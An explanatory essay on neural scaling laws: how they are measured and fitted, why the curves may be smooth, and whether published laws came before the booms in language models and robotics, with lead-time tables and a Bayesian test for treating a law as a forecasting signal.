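# Scaling laws as a forecasting tool: did they precede the language, image and video model booms?

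## What a neural scaling law is and how one is measured

A neural scaling law is a formula that relates an AI model's error to its size, the amount of data it learns from, or the amount of computation used to train it. Researchers find such a formula by training a series of small models, measuring the error of each and fitting a curve to the results. They then extend the curve to forecast the error of a much larger model before training it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported scaling laws for text, and *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) reported them for images, video and mathematics. Language, image and video models all advanced rapidly in the following years, and some people have concluded that a new scaling law is an early sign of rapid progress in its field.

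### Training, loss and compute

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called parameters. The number of parameters is the model's size. A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training starts with random parameters. A program feeds the model some text, checks the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters to raise that probability slightly. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

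The loss is the model's average error. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, measured in nats. Lower is better: the loss is 2.30 if that probability was one in ten, 0.69 if it was one in two, and zero if the model was certain. Since a model can memorise its training text, researchers usually measure the loss on text that they kept out of training. Kaplan and colleagues set aside about 660 million of their 23 billion tokens for this. Researchers can measure loss the same way on anything they can cut into a sequence. Henighan and colleagues, for example, had models predict small pictures one colour value at a time.

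Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Each token takes roughly six operations per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters, so multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives a fair estimate. The usual unit in the early papers is the petaflop-day, the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second for 24 hours, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.4 petaflop-days.

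### Power laws and the two standard formulas

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. For example, if an error halves whenever the data quadruples, then 1, 4, 16 and 64 units of data give errors of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. On ordinary axes, this curve falls steeply at first and then becomes nearly flat. On logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications (1, 10, 100, 1,000), the same points lie on a straight line. The steepness of the line is the exponent, which is 0.5 in this example. Researchers usually draw scaling laws on logarithmic axes, where each step to the right takes several times as much of the resource as the step before. This can mislead newcomers, because the straight line looks like steady progress.

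Henighan and colleagues found that one general form fitted all the kinds of data they tried:

L(x) = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α

L is the loss, and x is whichever of parameters, data or compute is limiting the model. The exponent α sets how fast the loss falls as x grows. The constant x₀ sets the curve's position; when x equals x₀, the second term is exactly one nat. L∞ is the irreducible loss, which the curve approaches but never crosses. The rest is the reducible loss, and only this part follows a pure power law.

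L∞ is estimated by fitting and is not observed directly. It is usually interpreted as a measure of the randomness in the data. Nobody can say for certain which word follows "For lunch she had", however much text they have read, so even a perfect predictor would sometimes be wrong. That predictor's average surprise is the entropy of the data. Interpreting L∞ as this entropy assumes that an infinitely large model with unlimited data would match the real distribution exactly.

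How close a model gets to its floor varies widely between kinds of data. For pictures of 8 by 8 pixels, the fitted floor is 3.13 nats per token, and the formula gives a loss of 3.16 at one petaflop-day, only 0.03 above the floor. For pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, the floor is 2.21 and the loss at the same compute is 2.35, a gap of 0.14. Even a small gap can matter. When Henighan and colleagues retrained their image models to classify pictures, larger models kept doing better even at sizes where the original loss had nearly flattened. They could not estimate a floor for language, because even the largest models of the time showed no clear bend in the curve.

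A forecaster often wants to vary model size and data together. For that purpose Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used a form with two variables:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is again the irreducible loss. The term A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, which would remain even after perfect training. B/D^β is the loss added by training on a limited amount of data. Each term shrinks at a rate set by its own exponent. Since compute is about 6 × N × D, a fixed budget can go to a large model with little data or to a small model with a lot. The formula gives the split with the lowest loss, which researchers call compute-optimal.

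### From small runs to a forecast

Measuring a scaling law begins with a set of small training runs. Kaplan and colleagues trained models from 768 parameters up to 1.5 billion, on datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters. Apart from scale, the runs should be as alike as possible. Each also needs suitable settings, because a badly tuned model has a higher loss than a well-tuned one of the same size, which distorts the curve. In *Skaling* (2026), a study from Meta, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues therefore set the learning rate (how much each update changes the parameters) by a rule that accounts for both model size and data.

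Next, the researchers record the final loss of every run. Hoffmann and colleagues could use the loss on the training text because they had more text than any run used and each token was new to the model.

A computer then searches for the values of E, A, B, α and β that bring the formula closest to the recorded losses. Hoffmann and colleagues used a measure of mismatch that gives stray points less weight, and they started the search from many different places in case it settled on a poor answer. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the coloured dots in a published chart and fitted the same formula again. They got a floor of 1.82 instead of the original 1.69, and a data exponent of 0.37 instead of 0.28. One of the original researchers later confirmed that the first search had stopped too early.

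The original and corrected numbers can give nearly the same loss for a model but differ much more on how much room for improvement remains. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the original numbers give a loss of 1.92 and the corrected ones 1.97. The original numbers put that loss 0.23 above the floor, almost half again as much as the 0.16 given by the corrected ones.

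The choice of formula also affects how well the law fits. Videau and colleagues found that larger models gain more from extra data. A formula with separate terms for size and data can't capture this, because it assumes that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount at every model size. The resulting errors are small in the middle of the grid and grow toward its edges, where a model is very large or very small for its data. To correct them, Videau and colleagues raise the sum of the size and data terms to a power, which lets the effect of extra data depend on model size but adds one more number to fit.

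Researchers then extend the fitted curve to the scale they care about, train a model at that scale, and compare its result with the forecast. Hoffmann and colleagues applied their curves to the compute budget of Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters. The curves implied that this budget would be better spent on a model a quarter of the size, trained on about four times the data. To test this split, they trained such a model, Chinchilla, which outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks. Videau and colleagues tested the loss forecast directly. They fitted curves to runs of at most 4.9 billion parameters and forecast the loss of three larger ones, of 5.8 to 10.8 billion. The formula with separate terms missed by 5.2 per cent on average and the linked version by 0.7 per cent.

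### A worked forecast for language

For language models, Henighan and colleagues list the compute law as L = (C/(3.47 × 10^8))^−0.048, with C in petaflop-days. This multiplies out to a simpler expression:

L = 2.57 × C^−0.048

Suppose a laboratory has trained models with up to one petaflop-day of compute and wants to predict the loss with a thousand times more. The table shows the formula's predictions. The last column converts each loss to the typical probability that the model gives to the right token.

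| Compute (petaflop-days) | Loss (nats per token) | Probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.57 | about 1 in 13 |
| 10 | 2.30 | about 1 in 10 |
| 100 | 2.06 | about 1 in 8 |
| 1,000 | 1.84 | about 1 in 6 |

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.048, or 0.895, a reduction of a little over 10 per cent. Each further reduction of the same percentage takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

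Reducing the loss by equal amounts, rather than equal percentages, takes a larger multiple of compute each time. Going from 2.57 to 2.30 requires raising compute from 1 to 10 petaflop-days. A second drop of the same size requires about 130 petaflop-days, and a third about 2,600. Halving the original loss would require nearly 1.9 million times the starting compute. Unless the price of computation falls, a field that wants steady gains from scale alone has to keep multiplying its budget.

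This law has no floor term, so under it the loss approaches zero as compute grows without limit. Text is not perfectly predictable, so the formula must fail at some point. It can only describe the range of compute before the floor becomes noticeable.

### Why the curves are smooth

Nobody designed neural networks to follow power laws, and researchers do not agree on why they do. In most explanations, the cause is something in the data.

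One of them concerns the dimension of the data. A photograph contains thousands of pixel values, but real photographs differ from one another in far fewer ways. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, suppose that a network finds these d directions of variation and uses its parameters to divide the space they span into small cells. Within each cell, it approximates the right answer with a simple sloping surface. Halving the width of the cells cuts the squared error sixteenfold but requires 2^d times as many cells, and so 2^d times as many parameters. The loss therefore falls as N^(−4/d). Cutting the loss sixteenfold takes sixteen times as many parameters if the data has four dimensions, and about a trillion times as many if it has forty.

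This account explains why exponents are small and why the curves continue for so long. It worked well in artificial tasks where Sharma and Kaplan could set the dimension, but less well for language. The exponent for model size, 0.076, implies about 53 dimensions, but they measured at least 90. Their theory gives only a lower limit for the exponent, so the result does not refute it, but such a loose limit is of little use for forecasting. Text also fits poorly with the idea of a continuous space. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) observed scaling laws in models trained on random walks on graphs, where the data are discrete symbols with no obvious continuous space to divide.

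Another explanation treats learning as the collection of separate skills. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume that a model either has a skill or lacks it, that it learns the most frequently used skills first, and that the frequencies follow a power law. If the k-th most common skill is used with a frequency proportional to 1/k², the skills missing after the first n account for a share of cases proportional to about 1/n. A model with twice the parameters has room for twice as many skills, so its reducible loss halves. The loss falls smoothly even though the model learns each skill suddenly, because it is an average over thousands of skills.

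They showed this in an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks, where networks learned each subtask abruptly while the overall loss fell as a power law. Of seven real language models, the six smaller ones followed the expected line, but the largest deviated from it. Predictions of most individual tokens improved at several different scales, so each prediction would have to draw on several skills at once. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the theory treats skills as independent and leaves out how they build on one another.

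Neither account predicted the exponent for real text in advance. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They measured how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as more of the preceding text is available, and how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance between them. More training data lets a model learn weaker, more distant links, and the two rates together give the exponent for data with no free parameters. The prediction matched the curves of models they trained on a collection of short stories and on Wikipedia articles, both small datasets by current standards.

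Newer theories explain the exponent by how the network works instead. Language models use softmax to turn raw scores into probabilities. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026) shows in toy models that when softmax has to produce very confident answers, training slows and the loss falls as a power law with exponent 1/3. In this view, the details of the text hardly affect the exponent. The evidence from real models is suggestive. The two fitted data exponents for Chinchilla, 0.28 and 0.37, lie on either side of 1/3, while the language-statistics theory gives 0.14 to 0.19. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) suggests that both theories could be right, one for early training and the other for later.

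Their theory also gives an exponent of about 1/6 for compute, compared with 0.048 in the worked example. Most of the difference arises because 1/6 applies only to the loss above the floor, while 0.048 applies to the whole loss. With the corrected Chinchilla numbers, a model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens has a loss of 2.53, of which 28 per cent lies above the floor. An exponent of 1/6 on that part is equivalent to about 0.05 on the whole loss. Exponents from different fields can therefore be compared only after checking whether their formulas include a floor.

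### Outside the measured range

None of these explanations is settled. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) still describes first-principles explanations as limited, even in simple settings. The word "law" is therefore stronger than the evidence behind it. *What are Scaling Laws?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), uses the more careful phrase "empirical patterns". A curve that fits well at the scales researchers have tried is not guaranteed to hold beyond them. Kaplan and colleagues wrote of their own results that, without a theory, it is hard to tell when the laws can be trusted.

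They also found that their laws must eventually break down. Under their recipe, the amount of training data grows slowly as compute increases. At around 10,000 petaflop-days and a trillion parameters, the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows for that much text, so the two laws cannot both hold beyond that point. They could estimate the point only to within about a factor of ten in either direction. Their measurements followed straight lines throughout and showed no sign of the breakdown.

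The regular trend is also a trend in the average loss. Hu, Pan and colleagues point out in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) that performance on individual tasks can improve, stall or get worse while the average loss falls smoothly.

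## What it would mean for a scaling law to precede a boom

The claim that scaling laws precede booms means that once researchers publish a scaling law for a domain, a boom follows there within a few years. A boom is a period in which measured ability rises steeply together with use or investment. The belief in this pattern rests on history, because a falling average loss does not by itself imply rapid progress on anything people use.

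### Three readings of the claim

In the weakest sense, a scaling law preceded a boom if the law came before the boom started. Checking this requires only the two dates for each domain. But many other things also came before the language boom, and most of them would not help anyone predict the next boom.

A forecaster needs a stronger reading, in which a law raises the probability of a later boom. To test this, the forecaster lists domains without regard to how they turned out, then compares how often booms followed in domains with a law and in domains without one. The law also has to add information beyond what people could already see. If a field's results were improving every month before anyone fitted a curve, the curve may add nothing new.

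In the causal reading, a scaling law helps cause the boom by persuading companies and investors to pay for larger training runs. Evidence for this has to show that the people who controlled the money knew of the law, that they spent more because of it, and that the extra spending produced the progress. An unpublished law counts here, since a laboratory can act on its own measurements. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, a robotics company's account of its own work, reports that the company first saw predictable scaling laws in the period leading up to GEN-0, the model with which it published them in November 2025. An outside forecaster could use those laws only once they were published.

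Scaling laws could forecast booms without causing them, as a falling barometer forecasts a storm. They could also help cause a few booms and still be poor predictors, if most of them attract money that achieves little.

### Who has asserted which reading

Nobody appears to have described the full pattern, in which a scaling law came before the boom in each of language, images and video. The closest statement is in Import AI (2024), a newsletter by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. After Microsoft researchers found power laws for models that predict or imitate play in a video game, Clark wondered whether everything in AI has a scaling law. He named language, images and video among the domains where neural networks improve smoothly and predictably with scale, but did not say whether the laws came before the booms.

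Clark's forecasts for robotics do not depend on a fitted curve either. In the same issue of Import AI, he predicted useful household robots by the end of the decade, based on what a new robot model called π0 could do. In *Import AI 466*, Clark (2026) expected robotics to "take off" if robots learn to cope with unfamiliar homes and tasks.

The sources apply the timing reading only to language. In *What the AI Insiders Knew (and When They Knew It)*, Andrews argues that people inside the large AI companies knew years before ChatGPT that scaling would pay off. Andrews, who runs a web development firm, wrote this in 2026, after the outcome was known. In *WTF are Robotics Foundation Models!?*, the newsletter writer takschdube traces a sequence from language to images, video and now robots, but the pattern takschdube describes is the repeated use of enormous amounts of data.

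Causal statements are more common. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) says that scaling laws "have driven significant advancements" in language modelling and computer vision. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) says that many institutions began building large models because of the predictability of scaling laws and because such models can earn money in products like search engines. Ganguli, Hernandez and their colleagues, who include Clark, Kaplan and Henighan, all worked at Anthropic. They were well placed to know why laboratories made these decisions, but they were also describing the importance of their own discovery.

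Two companies promoting their own robotics products argue by analogy with other fields. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* states that scaling laws "underpinned progress in other domains" and that robotics had lacked them. Xiaomi (2026), the Chinese electronics company, similarly argued when introducing its robot model that language and vision advance by following scaling laws, and that robotics has missed out because data is scarce.

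Some investors have adopted the analogy. When USV, a venture capital firm, announced a stake in Generalist, it wrote that robotics had entered "the era of scaling laws", as language models had a few years earlier. It also praised a newer model, GEN-1, for raising success rates from 64 to 99 per cent on some tasks while working three times as fast. Because USV cited these results too, the announcement shows that it had the law in mind, but not that it would have stayed out without it. Another investor, mhdempsey, describes the same reasoning more critically in *Robotics FOMO, Scaling Laws, & Technology Forecasting*. In this account, investors picked up the term between 2022 and 2024, came to treat scaling laws as "a global truth" and applied them to robotics. If so, investors were putting money into robotics because of scaling laws for language before Generalist had published one for robots.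 That would support the view that scaling laws can help cause booms, though in this case a law from one domain would have helped to finance a boom in another.

### When a boom starts

Benchmark scores, numbers of users and investment are all measurable signs of a boom, but they can give very different starting dates. For language models, Lee notes in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (2026) that many researchers see GPT-3, released in 2020, as the key breakthrough, while most people first heard of such models through ChatGPT in 2022. Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws in January 2020, so the lead time is about four months if the boom began with the GPT-3 paper and nearly three years if it began with ChatGPT. Even people who followed the field did not take notice right away. The essayist Gwern recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that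 the GPT-3 paper met with "no fanfare and much scoffing".

Investment figures do not give a clearer date. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 459*, reports economists' estimates that US spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. Spending grew by a factor of about 2.4 each year, so the figures show no sudden acceleration. They also combine spending on language models with spending on every other use of AI.

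In robotics, whether the scaling law preceded the boom can depend on which event is taken as the sign of a boom. Lee dates the field's "GPT-3 moment" to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a language-and-image model trained to output robot actions. Radical Ventures, an investor in Generalist, reports that researchers at leading laboratories gave the same label to GEN-1.5, which came out around August 2026. Generalist's scaling law came after RT-2 but before GEN-1.5.

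Benchmark results support the later date. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, tracks the best system's odds of beating π0. Those odds rose 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026 and more than ninefold in the following three months. The starting date still depends on which tasks are counted. In the year to August, there was no measurable progress on precision tasks, but the share of tasks the best system completed at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 17 to 25 per cent.

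Investment can also rise before ability does. The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* describes roboticists as "flush with venture cash" while their machines still struggled to untangle cables and chop vegetables. If investment were the only criterion, a robotics boom would have started by then. Also requiring a steep rise in ability would put the start later and make the definition harder to satisfy with enthusiasm alone.

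### When a law counts as discovered

The date of a scaling law's discovery depends just as much on the definition. It could be the date of the first power-law fit, the first fit over many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), or the first fit that a team used to plan a large training run.

According to Ganguli and colleagues, one group first noticed that machine translation and speech recognition improved smoothly as models grew. Later work turned the relationship into a formula and tested it. Kaplan and colleagues then measured it for language models, the largest of which was about two million times the size of the smallest. Counting from the earliest observation gives a longer lead time for language. Counting from the first training run planned with a scaling law can shorten the lead time or even place the law after the boom. Hoffmann and colleagues used their curves to choose the size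 of Chinchilla in 2022, two years after GPT-3, though an earlier planned run would make the starting date earlier.

*The Fickleness of Scaling Laws*, an essay from mhdempsey's venture firm, Compound, sets a much stricter standard. A law must hold over enough orders of magnitude that a team can confidently spend millions of dollars on a large run. It must not depend on particular technical choices, and the resulting models must be able to answer new scientific or commercially relevant questions. By this standard, very few teams outside language have convincingly shown a law. Requiring reliability is useful to a forecaster, but requiring useful models makes the claim partly circular, because if a curve counts as a law only once it has led to valuable models, laws will go together with success by definition. A fairer test would consider only how wide a range the curve covers and how well it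 predicts larger models that the researchers left out of the fit.

In robotics, the date of the first scaling law also depends on the criteria. In May 2024, Sartor and Thompson published what they call the first comprehensive study to quantify scaling laws for robot models, an analysis of 327 papers. Radical Ventures calls Generalist the first company to demonstrate clear scaling laws in robotics, which would put the date at November 2025. The table combines these two dates with the two "GPT-3 moments".

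| Start of the boom | Law dated May 2024 | Law dated November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| RT-2, July 2023 | Law 10 months after the boom began | Law 28 months after the boom began |
| GEN-1.5, about August 2026 | Law 27 months before | Law 9 months before |

Any of these answers can be reached without getting a fact wrong. A fair test therefore requires setting both criteria before looking at the dates, then applying them to every domain.

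### Rival explanations

Even if scaling laws clearly and repeatedly came before booms, the order alone would not explain why. Both could have a common cause, such as plentiful data, which lets researchers fit a curve over a wide range and lets companies train a useful product. Compound argues that language was unusually lucky in this respect because the internet supplied an almost unlimited free dataset and a good method of cutting text into tokens already existed. Cheaper computation could also produce both the law and the boom. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, quotes the pseudonymous AI researcher Nostalgebraist, who traces the current state of AI to the realisation that models improve predictably with more data. Nostalgebraist adds that the larger models were possible because hardware had improved rapidly for years.

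If a common cause, such as newly available data and chips, led to both the law and the boom, there would be less reason to think the law caused the boom. The law could still help forecast it by showing that the right conditions were in place. To test whether laws also contribute to booms, a researcher could look for domains where data and suitable chips had been available for some time before anyone published a law. If spending there jumped soon after publication, and investors cited the law as their reason, the law probably contributed to the increase.

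Researchers may also choose to measure laws where progress is already visible. A careful measurement can take hundreds of training runs, and few organisations would pay for that in a field that looked hopeless. Sartor and Thompson observed that scaling laws in robotics had received little study despite the growing adoption of foundation models (large models trained for many uses). In that case, adoption was under way before much of the measurement. Where adoption usually comes first, someone watching the field could have predicted the boom without the law. A law is useful in a forecast only if it improves on an estimate based on recent progress, investment and available data.

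Another problem is that language, images and video are usually chosen as examples in hindsight, because they are known to have taken off. Scaling laws are so common that anyone who looks back from a success will probably find one in its past. In covering a new family of protein models, Clark remarked that its developers had found scaling laws, "like most parts of contemporary AI". As more domains turn out to have scaling laws, finding a new one becomes less useful for predicting which domains will boom.

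### Four combinations of law and boom

To test the forecasting reading, a researcher has to sort domains into four groups, counting only laws published before any boom began.

| | Boom followed | No boom followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Law published first** | The sign was right | False alarm |
| **No law published first** | Missed boom | No sign and no boom |

Some domains are hard to classify. A domain may have no published scaling law because nobody tried to measure one, because the attempt failed, or because a company kept the result private. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a candidate for a boom that no scaling law preceded, because it has only 93 million parameters and Compound considers its family of models the most successful in AI for science. However, a small model can still have a scaling law. A domain that has not boomed may still do so, so the test needs a deadline,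 such as five years after a law's publication, and must exclude domains that have not reached it.

Counting the booms that followed a scaling law is not enough to show that such laws forecast booms, because the count leaves out domains that had a law but did not boom. Suppose, as an invented example, that 5 of 20 domains boomed and all 5 had a law beforehand. If 12 of the other 15 also had one, then 5 of the 17 domains with a law boomed, or 29 per cent, which is barely above the 25 per cent for all domains. If only 1 of the other 15 had a law, the figure is 5 out of 6, or 83 per cent.

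Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, expresses this in terms of odds:

odds of a boom given a law = prior odds × P(law | boom) / P(law | no boom)

P(law | boom) is the share of booming domains that had a law first, and P(law | no boom) is the share among the rest. In the example, the prior odds are 5 to 15, and a law multiplies them by P(law | boom) / P(law | no boom), which is 1.25 in the first case and 15 in the second. Estimating this ratio requires data on domains that did not boom, including those where researchers published a law and little followed, because the booming domains supply only the numerator.

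## Language models: from the first scaling laws to ChatGPT

Researchers fitted scaling laws to language models years before most people had heard of such models. Baidu, the Chinese internet company, published laws for language and three other domains in December 2017. OpenAI published its own in January 2020, followed by GPT-3 in May 2020 and ChatGPT in November 2022. The laws came first, by four months to almost five years depending on which paper and release are compared, but the evidence that they helped cause the boom is mixed.

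### Baidu's curves of 2017

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) studied translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each domain, they took a leading model, shuffled its training data and trained versions of the model on subsets that roughly doubled in size. For every subset, they searched for the model size with the lowest error on a fixed set of test examples, because a model too small for its data stops improving, which would bend the curve of error against dataset size. The experiments used about 50 years of processor time across many machines.

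Models trained on the smallest subsets learned almost nothing. With fewer than about 25 pictures of each kind of object, for instance, the image models did little better than guessing. On larger subsets, error fell as a power law of the amount of data in all four domains, but the exponents differed greatly. The last column of the table uses each exponent to show how much the data would have to grow to halve the error, assuming that the curve continued and had no floor.

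| Domain | Exponent for data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.309 | 9 times as much |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Translation | 0.128 | 225 times |
| Language modelling, by character | 0.0936 | 1,600 times |
| Language modelling, by word | 0.0656 | 39,000 times |

Judged by the 2017 exponents, language modelling was the least promising of the four domains. Hestness and colleagues concluded that language models would need "significantly more data to significantly improve accuracy". They thought a steeper curve could bring immense gains, but they found no way to produce one. Two quite different network designs gave almost exactly the same slope for word-level models, and adding layers shifted the line without changing its slope.

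The first scaling law may predate December 2017. Hestness and colleagues point out that Banko and Brill trained programs in 2001 to choose between easily confused words, using up to a billion words of text, and that the programs' errors also appear to follow a power law. Counting from 2001 would give a lead time of more than 20 years, which is too long to be useful.

### OpenAI's laws and the GPT-3 test

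Kaplan and colleagues worked mainly with transformers, the network design behind most later language models. An older design, the LSTM, predicted the first tokens of a passage equally well but fell behind on later ones. For transformers, the power laws held over eight orders of magnitude in compute, six in number of parameters and a little more than two in data. Doubling compute lowered the loss by about 3 per cent (an exponent of 0.050), doubling the parameters by about 5 per cent (0.076) and doubling the data by about 6 per cent (0.095).

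OpenAI's data exponent was higher than Baidu's 0.0656 for words but almost the same as its 0.0936 for characters, so halving the loss through data alone would still take well over a thousand times as much text. Kaplan and colleagues' advice on how to spend a compute budget made the prospects look better. They calculated that most of any increase should go into a larger model, with little extra text, and that training should stop while the loss is still about 10 per cent above the level where it would settle. For ten times the compute, this meant a model about 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much data. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Baidu's result had made text look like the bottleneck, but OpenAI's suggested that a laboratory with enough money for computation could make progress with the text it could already get.

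Four months later, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested the compute law in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They trained eight models on 300 billion tokens each, ranging from 125 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. GPT-3 had ten times as many parameters as any earlier model of its type. The power law held for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with only small deviations.

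The trend could easily have failed at that scale. In the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern admits thinking, despite the published laws, that the curves had already started to bend and that further scaling might be hard to justify once models reached 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 was larger than that, and its results showed no sign of a bend.

The law predicted only the loss, so Brown and colleagues also had to test whether a lower loss would make the model more useful. They gave GPT-3 tasks with an instruction or a few worked examples in its input, without training it further. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it scored 76 per cent without examples, 8 points above the previous record, and 86 per cent with them. Results on other tests were uneven. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 got 30 per cent right with examples, while an 11-billion-parameter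 model specially trained for such questions got 37 per cent. Across 42 benchmarks, average accuracy rose steadily with model size. It rose faster when the models were given examples, which the law had not predicted.

### Lead times

Other developers soon built models of similar size. Ganguli and colleagues list nine, with between 100 and 530 billion parameters, from companies in China, Israel, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Most were released in a cluster that began about a year after GPT-3. ChatGPT followed in November 2022.

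The table gives the lead time in months for each combination of law and starting date. It includes Hoffmann and colleagues' March 2022 law, which corrected OpenAI's advice.

| Law | GPT-3, May 2020 | Wave of large models, about May 2021 | ChatGPT, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, December 2017 | 29 | about 41 | 59 |
| OpenAI, January 2020 | 4 | about 16 | 34 |
| Corrected law, March 2022 | law 22 months late | law about 10 months late | 8 |

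If a boom requires both a steep rise in ability and a rise in use or investment, the wave of 2021 is the most defensible starting date. GPT-3 had shown the rise in ability, and a year later a group of companies was paying for models of that size, each of which probably cost millions of dollars. OpenAI's law preceded this wave by about 16 months, and Baidu's by nearly three and a half years. An investor or a rival laboratory could have acted on OpenAI's law within 16 months, but only if they had recognised its importance almost at once.

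### The mistake in OpenAI's advice

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, produced the corrected law. They estimated the best split between model size and data in three ways. In one, they set nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each, giving smaller models more text. At every budget, the loss was lowest at some intermediate size. The best size and the best amount of data both grew roughly as the square root of the budget.

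OpenAI's and DeepMind's recommendations diverge quickly as compute budgets grow. For a hundredfold increase in compute, OpenAI's exponents imply a model 29 times larger and 3.5 times as much data, while DeepMind's imply increasing both about tenfold. GPT-3 had been trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter and Gopher, DeepMind's earlier model, on about one. Chinchilla, which DeepMind built to test the new split, was trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

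Hoffmann and colleagues trace much of the error to the learning rate, which developers usually lower gradually during training on a schedule fixed in advance. Kaplan and colleagues gave all their models the same schedule, long enough for about 130 billion tokens, and treated the losses recorded along the way as the results of shorter runs. But partway through a long schedule the learning rate is still high, and the loss is higher than it would be if the schedule had been planned to end there, so short runs looked worse than they were.

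This made the best model size seem to rise faster with compute than it really did. The distortion was greatest at small budgets, where it favoured small models trained for longer. It faded as budgets grew and runs came closer to the full schedule, so larger models looked better. Kaplan and colleagues had tried different schedules and found that they hardly mattered once a model had converged, meaning that its loss had stopped falling. But they advised stopping training long before that point.

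OpenAI's use of small models added to the problem. Many of the models in its experiments had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of DeepMind's had more than 500 million. Hoffmann and colleagues saw the line bend slightly at large budgets, so small models are a poor basis for predicting large ones. They warned that this bend might make even their own estimates of the best model size too high. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), later researchers have reproduced the DeepMind team's main result and found it robust to sizeable perturbations.

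Baidu's earlier experiments had given a hint that something was wrong. In them, the best model size for language grew only as about the 0.7 power of the data, so data had to grow faster than the model. Kaplan and colleagues noted that their own result pointed in the opposite direction. The two teams measured slightly different things, since Baidu looked for the best model for a given dataset and Kaplan's team looked for the best model for a given compute budget. Still, two careful studies disagreed about whether the model or the data should grow faster, and DeepMind's answer fell between theirs.

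OpenAI's mistake about how to split compute between model size and training data did little harm to its forecast that more compute would keep lowering the loss. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted to DeepMind's data, the formula gives a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a difference of little more than 1 per cent. The difference is small because the loss changes slowly around the best split. Kaplan and colleagues had calculated that a model can be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.2 times the best size and still reach the same loss with at most 20 per cent more compute.

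The error in cost was much larger. Using the same constants, a better split between model size and training data would have reached Gopher's loss with roughly half the compute. Chinchilla, a quarter of Gopher's size, was also much cheaper to run once trained. Anyone who used the 2020 law to estimate the cost of a given level of performance would have overestimated it.

The wrong advice may even have made GPT-3 easier to build. By DeepMind's estimates, the best use of GPT-3's compute would have been to train a model of about 50 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens, but the whole GPT-3 dataset contained only about 500 billion. To follow the correct law, OpenAI would have had to collect about twice as much text or reuse what it had. Instead, it could train a very large model on its existing text.

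Developers no longer follow the corrected split closely either. *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use has reason to train a smaller model for longer, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter.

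### Did the law help to cause the boom?

Language models were growing rapidly before OpenAI published its scaling law. Brown and colleagues trace the largest ones from 100 million parameters in 2018 to 1.5 billion with GPT-2 in 2019 and 11 billion later that year, a 110-fold increase in under two years. Developers could see that each larger model did better than the last, so they did not need the law to try the next size.

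Large investments also came before the law. On 22 July 2019, six months before the paper, Microsoft (2019) announced that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI and build a computing platform with it. In its own announcement, OpenAI (2019) wrote that the platform would "scale to AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and pointed to AI's advances each year since 2012. OpenAI later trained GPT-3 on a cluster that Microsoft provided.

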